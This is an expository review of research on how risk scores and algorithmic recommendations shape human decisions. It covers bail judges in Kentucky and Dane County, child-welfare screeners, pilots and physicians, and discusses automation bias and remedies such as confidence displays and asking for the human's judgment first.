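Courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but in Kentucky the scores came first. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer would telephone a judge, describe the person and the alleged offence, and sometimes mention the risk level, though not the number of points. The judge decided within a few minutes. A new law then required officers to report the level in every case and attached a recommendation to the low and moderate levels, but it did not change how risk was calculated. A judge could still override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

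Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law required police to stop making arrests. One comparison used high-risk defendants, who never received a recommendation, as a control group. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31%.

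Another comparison looked only at defendants close to the cut-off, whose risk is nearly the same on either side. After the law, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above. The recommendation cannot explain all of this gap, because defendants just below the cut-off are also labelled "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them have a previous felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law as well, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. For comparison, 16% of defendants with exactly 14 points got lenient bail.

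The law also made officers report the risk level, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. In that case, part of the change would be an effect of the score. To estimate how often judges had used the levels before the law, Albright compared defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. Both groups get the same recommendation, so any gap between them there reflects the label alone. The gap was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. The earlier gap was about 80% as large, which suggests that judges had used the label in about 80% of cases before the law, assuming they used it in every case afterward.

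After allowing for the remaining 20%, the recommendation raises the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% for these marginal cases. The 80% figure is rough, since the change in the gap at the lower boundary was not statistically significant. But the conclusion does not depend on it much, because even the largest correction consistent with it leaves most of the effect in place.

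Albright also checked defendants accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could tell from the phone call that these people were low risk, so the label added almost no information. The rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Why advice changes decisions

The recommendation in Kentucky changed judges' decisions even though it gave most of them little new information, since it followed mechanically from a risk level they already knew. Albright argues that it changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. The mistake is public when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well. This gives judges a reason to be stricter than the evidence warrants. A recommendation to release weakens that reason, because the judge can share the blame with the legislature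 that wrote it.

Leniency rose where the recommendation applied and stayed about the same where it did not, which fits this account. But the court records show what judges decided and not why, so the study cannot separate fear of blame from other explanations. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they felt they should defer to a state law, or because agreeing was slightly less trouble than giving a reason.

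Albright does cite some anecdotes that support the blame account. Judges in New York City said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model decisions in which a person who goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong suffers an extra penalty on top of the ordinary loss from the error. The penalty could come from an audit, a lawsuit or public anger. It could also be psychological, since people tend to feel a loss more keenly when they can compare it with a default they rejected.

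The penalty changes the threshold. Let d be the penalty for missing a case after advice to intervene, and e the penalty for a needless intervention after advice not to intervene. Suppose a doctor considers a missed case of sepsis three times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, with d = 6 and e = 2.

| Advice | Doctor's threshold for treating | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN) | 1/4 = 25% |
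| Treat | c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN + d) | 1/10 = 10% |
| Do not treat | (c_FP + e) / (c_FP + c_FN + e) | 3/6 = 50% |

Suppose the software advises treatment. The doctor considers the advice, examines the patient and puts the chance of sepsis at 15%, which is too low to justify antibiotics given how the doctor weighs unnecessary treatment against a missed case. The doctor prescribes them anyway, because a missed case would be much harder to defend after the software advised treatment. If the software had advised against treatment and the doctor had put the chance at 40%, the same mechanism would have left untreated a patient who should have had the drug. In both cases the doctor had information the software lacked, but the penalty for going against the advice kept that information from affecting the decision.

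McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties make people follow advice more and, from the designer's point of view, make decisions worse or at best no better. In some settings, giving any recommendation, even an informative one, is worse than giving none. The distortion tends to be greatest in difficult cases, where a doctor could easily be wrong either way and so has a strong reason to side with the advice. A doctor who is certain of the diagnosis can safely ignore it.

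The model implies that software should not always recommend what it would do if it were in charge. For example, if people are afraid to override one of the two recommendations, the software should give that one less often. It also implies that the software should be able to make no recommendation when it is unsure. With suitable cut-offs, a system with this option does at least as well as either the software or the person alone, provided that making no recommendation carries no penalty.

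Scores can create the same problem, since a doctor may read a high score as advice to treat. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding mid-range scores can then improve decisions, even though it removes information. Withholding scores could never help a person who feels no penalty for going against the advice. A designer would therefore need to know roughly how strongly users feel bound by the advice, and the model does not provide an estimate of this.

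The basic model also assumes that, apart from the penalty, the designer and the user weigh the two errors in the same way. Kentucky's legislature evidently thought that judges worried too much about visible mistakes. In that situation, the influence of a recommendation may offset an existing distortion, and Albright suggests that advice can bring decision-makers' incentives closer to public objectives. This is an improvement only if the legislature weighed the errors better than the judges did.

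### Measuring whether advice improves decisions

The Kentucky study shows that recommendations change judges' decisions. To find out whether those decisions improve, researchers need to know how each defendant would behave if released, but they can observe this only for the defendants whom judges did release. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

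A judge may detain a defendant for a reason that is not in the data, such as something the defendant said in court. We therefore can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly selected the cases in which a judge received the PSA scores and recommendation. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

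Random assignment lets researchers calculate how advice changes the number of errors, even though they cannot calculate the total. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without advice, the judge releases 750 on a signature bond, and 150 of them commit a crime. With advice, the judge releases 740, and 140 commit a crime. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. That number is unknown, but 600 of these people were released in each group, so about the same number in each must have needlessly faced cash bail. The advice has therefore prevented ten crimes without increasing needless bail.

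The table gives the results for the 1,891 cases in the trial's interim data.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agrees with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Recommendation is cash bail, judge gives a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Recommendation is a signature bond, judge sets cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge sets cash bail, in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

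When the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in about 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Changes toward and away from cash bail nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed. Accuracy did not improve significantly, whether the outcome to prevent was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues present these figures as an illustration of their method, not as the final results of the trial.

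They also asked what would have happened if the county had followed the recommendation in every case. No group of defendants in the trial was treated that way, so selective labels are a problem again. When the judge imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release, nobody knows what the defendant would have done if released as recommended. The researchers therefore calculated the result under the best and worst assumptions about these defendants, who are few enough for the range to be informative. Always following the recommendation would have led to significantly more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. For violent crime, it would also have produced more errors overall. The researchers got a similar result when they asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide from the same facts.

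This is limited evidence against the scores, because the trial tested the scores and the threshold together and can't separate their effects. The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. Much of the excess could come from the risk tolerance built into the county's framework, in which case a different threshold applied to the same scores would have produced better recommendations.

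The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. With missed court dates as the outcome, the judge's unaided decisions were clearly better than the recommendation alone if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. With violent crime as the outcome, they were clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. At lower ratios, the data were inconclusive. The recommendation alone was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

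### When judges override the algorithm

Testing whether judges predict better than an algorithm requires separating the prediction from the threshold. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) does this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them will perform as well as the algorithm, because at the same release rate the results can differ only if the judge releases different people.

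They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm's rule would have released some people whom a given judge detained, so the researchers had to deal with selective labels too. They relied on the court's shift system, which assigns cases to judges almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, and the people they release show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges with different release rates.

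The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. On average, their overrides increased misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random choices.

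The better and worse judges overrode recommendations at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After handling the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other defendants whose risk was low.

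The study's estimates show roughly what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they are usually too imprecise to identify which ones. The study therefore does not make it possible to let the best 10% keep their discretion and require the others to follow the algorithm. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but were otherwise similar to the rest in background and experience.

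The comparison also assumes that preventing misconduct is the judge's only legitimate aim. That is reasonable for these bail judges, because the law in this city directs them to consider nothing else. It is not reasonable in sentencing, where a judge may also consider what punishment the offender deserves. An override that looks like a bad prediction may instead reflect a different aim. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem.

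*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies a sentencing instrument that Virginia introduced to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges changed their sentences in response, but there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration, partly because judges were regularly lenient with young offenders, who are more likely than older ones to reoffend. The Washington Informer, a regional newspaper, reports the researchers' view that this probably reflects a long-standing practice of treating youth as a reason for leniency, rather than a mistake about risk. Simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young offenders.

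Other departures from the advice are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, note that Black defendants in the Virginia data received longer sentences relative to the recommendations, which may reflect bias. Being free to override the advice let judges take account of youth, but it may also have let them discriminate.

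### When workers catch a wrong score

People may still be useful as a check on a system that has malfunctioned. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies this at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. A tool estimates the chance that each child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call, and shows the worker a single score from 1 to 20. If the removal score for any child is 18 or higher, the case is labeled "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, this is a recommendation, because the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

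After the tool had been running for some time, the county discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the worker had seen and done. Workers' decisions had changed after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

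The workers could check the score against the call they had heard and the administrative records from which the tool drew its inputs. If the fault had made the tool miss a parent's criminal record, a worker could still find it. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right inputs. The finding is therefore good evidence that people can catch faulty data, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a correctly calculated score is misleading about a particular family.

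### Why the results differ

Hotline workers used their discretion well and most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not, probably in part because the workers had more information beyond the algorithm's inputs. The judges generally decided before the hearing, which then lasted less than five minutes, using a written report that contained little more than those inputs. The hotline workers could draw on a conversation. The errors also differed in how easily they could be detected. Anyone who checks the records can spot a zero where a record should be, but nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will come to court in three months.

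The two bail studies that assessed accuracy seem to conflict more directly, since the algorithm was less accurate than the judge in Dane County and more accurate than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared decisions at different rates of cash bail, while Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed. An algorithm can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its threshold is badly chosen. The two places also had different instruments and judges, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

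Kentucky's recommendations had a much larger effect on decisions than Dane County's. They all favored leniency, state law supported them, and they applied to a large number of defendants from whom judges had been demanding money. In Dane County, some recommendations favored leniency and others favored stricter treatment. The judge already agreed with 70% of them, so they could change only the other 30% of decisions.

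### How large the effects are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk-assessment instruments have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give particular weight to the null result of the Dane County trial, the first field trial to randomly assign such advice to judges. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which found lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). With an odds ratio of 0.63, an incarceration rate of 30% would fall to about 21%, a drop that is not obviously small. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

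The possible gains look larger than the actual ones. In a 2018 simulation that the review describes, Jon Kleinberg and other researchers found that a machine-learning model deciding bail could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or detention by up to 41.9%. In practice, judges use simpler instruments, whose discrimination scores in the pretrial studies ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, and they often override the instruments' recommendations. The simulation estimates what might happen if a better model made every decision, so it doesn't show that giving judges the model's advice would achieve gains close to these.

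The review finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on the advice, and notes that its influence in Virginia weakened over time. These findings are only partly reassuring, because high-quality studies cover only a few instruments, nearly all of them in the United States. The review also does not cite Albright, whose results are the clearest evidence that a recommendation can substantially change judges' decisions without giving them new information.

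## Automation bias: when people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made the opposite mistake, and would have done better to follow the algorithm than to override it. Experiments with pilots and doctors more often find people following a wrong system even though they could check it.

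Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong output without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a doctor starts antibiotics because of a sepsis alert even though the patient's chart clearly points to another cause. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when a nurse walks past a deteriorating patient because no alert has sounded. Errors of omission can happen without any advice, even with a system that only displays scores, as long as people have come to expect a warning from it.

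### The flight-simulation experiments

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red zone.

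Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
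| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one participant followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them. On average, participants thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain why they followed wrong instructions. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

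The aid still raised the total score, because its help on 88 events outweighed its harm on the other 12. At these rates, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would have lowered the score. This calculation counts every event equally, but in a real cockpit one missed emergency could matter more than a hundred routine prompts.

The participants were students, but trained pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

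### Describing the situation or recommending a response

The flight aid told people what to do, so the experiment could not show whether an aid that only described the situation would have caused fewer errors. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested this in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, and the right response depends on where the ice is. The researchers divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, 16 of them with ice.

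One group had a status display that showed where the ice was, another had a command display that recommended a response, and a third had neither. The status display is close to a score, although it gives a location instead of a probability. Both displays were correct 70% of the time.

Accurate information from either display helped, and inaccurate information left pilots worse off than those with no display. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who describe the larger engineering project behind the study, give stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots stalled 30% of the time with no display, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If these rates applied to all the icy approaches, pilots whose display was wrong 30% of the time would have stalled on about 39% of them. The displays would have had to be right about 83% of the time for pilots using them to stall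 no more often than pilots without one.

Wrong information did more harm on the command display than on the status display, and more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Pilots with a status display still had to work out a response, which probably gave them a better chance to notice that the diagnosis did not fit the aircraft's behavior. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, add that a command display may still be better when a pilot has to respond at once, even if it sometimes recommends the wrong action.

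This is the most direct evidence that a recommendation can be more dangerous than a description based on the same information. But each group had only nine pilots, and wrong information on the status display also made pilots perform worse than they would have unaided.

### At which stage performance suffers

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a broader version of this finding. Three of them helped write a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis found that more automation improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

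Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance always rose with the degree of automation, and −1 would mean that it always fell. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down.

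Six of the experiments compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects a response. The correlations were much stronger in these six, at +0.68 and −0.90. Moving from scores to recommendations therefore seemed to bring both the largest benefit and the largest risk.

The −0.90 figure should be read with caution. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the researchers selected the six experiments after the main analysis. Rankings also show only the direction of an effect, so a small but statistically significant loss counts as much as a severe one. Most of the participants were students.

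In this analysis, a breakdown also meant that the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand, which is a different problem from following wrong advice. The researchers counted errors of commission and omission under situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening. Situation awareness had a weaker correlation with the degree of automation, at −0.29.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. They found no support for the effect and concluded that it "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

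Wickens and colleagues reply that the study did not test what happens when the software itself fails. The simulated failure was in a plant valve, and the software that guided the operators kept working, which might well have made the failure easier to handle. They also note that the study included only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect.

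The point about the valve is good, but it shows only that the nuclear study was not a proper test, not that experts in complex workplaces are subject to the effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether they are remains an open question. The icing experiment is more informative about wrong advice because it used professional pilots and an aid that gave them false information.

### Doctors who receive wrong diagnoses

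The same problem arises when physicians use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

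Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. The advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

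Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the result shows the effect of bad information, not a bias specific to machines. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups believed their advice came from ChatGPT. A textbook error or a confident colleague might mislead a doctor just as easily.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need control groups who receive the same recommendations, with and without the errors, but believe they come from a human specialist. If the errors lower those physicians' scores by 14 points, as they did with ChatGPT, the problem is bad information. If the drop is only 5 points, the other 9 are specific to the machine. A group with no advice would show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none, which the trial also leaves open.

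The reason doctors accept wrong advice from an AI affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the danger, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient whatever the reason. A course that warns doctors about AI will help most if they trust machines too readily. If they would believe the same error from anyone, they need better ways to check the advice itself.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

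A person can follow wrong advice without having relied on it too much. If a system is usually right and nothing about a case suggests otherwise, the best policy is to follow it, even though that policy will sometimes fail. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates how often a person follows a system from how well the person chooses when to follow it. It defines reliance as the probability that a person adopts the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own judgment.

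Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and one of them is right each time. The model is right in 54 of the 60 routine cases and 10 of the 40 unusual ones. A doctor who can tell the two types apart should follow the model in the routine cases and their own judgment in the unusual ones, which gives 84 correct diagnoses (54 + 30).

| How the doctor behaves | Reliance | Correct diagnoses |
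|---|---|---|
| Follows the model in routine cases only | 60% | 84 |
| Always follows the model | 100% | 64 |
| Follows the model in 60 cases picked at random | 60% | About 53 |

The doctor who always follows the model relies on it too much. The doctor who picks at random relies on it as often as the best doctor does, but in the wrong cases, and gets the worst result. A general warning to trust the model less might help the first doctor but not the second, who needs a way to tell which advice is sound.

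*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, concludes that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. It also finds that more experienced clinicians, who tend to perform better, trusted AI less than junior ones did. So the group that needed advice least also relied on it least, even though individual clinicians were poor at judging particular cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in 10 of them, but it also describes clinicians who relied on AI too little, dismissing alerts or losing trust in a system after seeing it make a mistake.

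### Physicians who kept trusting a useless classification

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people stop trusting a bad system once they have seen enough results, in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was useless because the chance of recovery was the same in both groups.

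| | Experiment 1: treatment works | Experiment 2: treatment does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovered with treatment / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share treated: "high" / "low" patients | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating given: "high" / "low" patients | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated "high" patients more often and believed that the treatment worked better for them. In the second, they also judged an ineffective treatment to be substantially effective. The classification influenced which evidence they collected. On average, they left only six or seven of the 30 "high" patients untreated, so they saw few cases of what happened without the drug. They left about 19 of the "low" patients untreated, and around 13 of those would have recovered anyway, yet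 they still rated the drug at 47 out of 100 for that group.

The system in these experiments only assigned each patient to a class, so its output was a score. Limiting a system to scores therefore doesn't prevent automation bias. A wrong score can also keep people from gathering the evidence that would show it's wrong.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Reasonable deference explains the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which were about results the physicians had just seen. The experiments are also relevant to the dispute over ChatGPT. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with a classification that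 the researchers had not explicitly described as coming from AI. This suggests that people can defer to a wrong label without particular trust in machines, although neither study directly tested whether describing the classification as AI made a difference.

### Two uses of AI in mammography

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

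| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

AI has improved results in real screening. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Radiologists working with the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant.

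These results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors and looked at what happened when the advice was wrong, while Gommers and colleagues measured performance across all the women, with the errors the software actually made. A system can improve results overall and still mislead people when it is wrong, as the flight-simulation aid did.

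The two studies also used the AI's output differently. Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggested answer to the question they had to answer, so agreeing was the easiest response. In the Swedish trial, the score mainly directed radiologists' attention. A score that was too low could mean that a scan had no second reader, but one radiologist still examined it and decided whether the woman needed further tests. However, the software also marked suspicious areas on some scans, which partly suggested an answer, and a radiologist may have looked less carefully elsewhere.

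Sorting the scans was an action, since the assignment took effect without anyone's approval. It was still probably safer than the recommendations in Dratsch's experiment, because a mistake changed how many people checked the scan without suggesting a conclusion to them. The trial did not compare the two uses of AI directly, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from this design and how much from accurate software.

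### Warnings and a second person

The simplest remedy is to tell people to check the advice. Skitka tested several versions of this with 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Some received ordinary instructions, some were told they had to verify every instruction from the aid, and some learned about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each instruction.

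Only the training about the errors made a detectable difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after the order to verify. The on-screen prompt had no effect, which is a bad sign for safeguards that depend on people approving an agent's actions. A second person did not help either, even though that person was also responsible for watching the display. None of the measures reduced errors of omission, perhaps because a missing announcement gives people nothing to verify.

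### Asking for the human's judgment first

A doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may be less inclined to adopt the software's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first. In both groups, the model then compared the two analyses, listing agreements and disagreements and criticising each proposed diagnosis.

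Clinicians who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the group that saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

This does not show that asking for the human's judgment first fails to protect against wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the model alone scored at least as well as the clinicians, so anything that made them follow it more would tend to raise their scores. Asking first may protect people from bad advice but also lead them to use less of the good advice, and the trial mostly measured the second effect. After consulting the model, clinicians who had answered first improved their scores for diagnosis and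 next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

The order also affected the model. When the clinician went first, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. An apparent second opinion may therefore partly repeat the clinician's own. A designer could avoid this by withholding the clinician's diagnoses from the model until it has finished its analysis.

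### Showing confidence and reasons

People can better judge when to follow advice if the display shows how reliable it is in each case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots and a decision aid for in-flight icing. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Over 28 simulated approaches each, the pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

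This remedy depends on how reliable the confidence figure is. It would help little, and might do harm, with a language model that outputs 95% confidence whether its answer is right or wrong.

A confidence figure is useful only if it falls when the advice is likely to be wrong, and other information shown with a recommendation can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 members of the public whether to lend money to a series of applicants. The AI's recommendation was wrong in 4 of 12 cases. Some participants also saw the profit or loss that the system predicted for each choice. They followed the recommendations more often than the others did, especially the wrong ones, and tended to be worse at telling good advice from bad. These are preliminary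 results from a pilot study. A plausible reason for them is that the system calculated its recommendation from the same predictions, so a bad prediction produced both a wrong recommendation and a figure that seemed to justify it.

Explanations of AI advice have had similarly mixed effects in medicine. The review of AI-assisted medical decisions found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and reduced their trust in error-prone ones, but sometimes made them more willing to accept incorrect advice.

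### Offering several options or none

A system could also list several options instead of one, a distinction that matters in the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on medical software. A list gives the doctor a reason to compare them, but it helps only if it includes the right answer. Ranking the list still gives the top option an advantage. The model in Everett's trial listed several diagnoses, but the trial did not compare this with offering only one.

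McLaughlin and Spiess's theoretical model supports withholding advice when the software is uncertain. The stall rates from the icing experiment suggest roughly how much this could help. If the aid could detect and withhold all wrong information, and pilots then flew as well as those with no display, they would stall 18% of the time in the 70% of cases with accurate information and 30% of the time in the rest, or about 22% overall. The rate is 39% when the display always shows something and 30% with no display. A real aid would reduce stalls by less, because it would sometimes show wrong information that it had rated as reliable.

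Withholding advice could also cause errors of omission. The students in the flight simulator missed 41% of the events that their aid did not announce, probably because they took the lack of an alert to mean that nothing needed attention. A system that withholds advice should therefore indicate that its output is uncertain, so that people do not mistake a blank display for an all-clear.

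## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

The remedies for automation bias help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but for some predictions the right answer depends on which answer people hear, because they act on it and change the outcome. A bank that rates an applicant as likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and calls predictions performative when publishing or using them changes the chance of the predicted event. A prediction can also make the event less likely, as when a forecast of crime sends police to a street and their presence deters the crime.

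A performative score affects the outcome it predicts, so the accuracy of the bank's score depends on how the bank uses it. The guarantees of calibration don't cover this case, because they assume that predictions don't affect outcomes.

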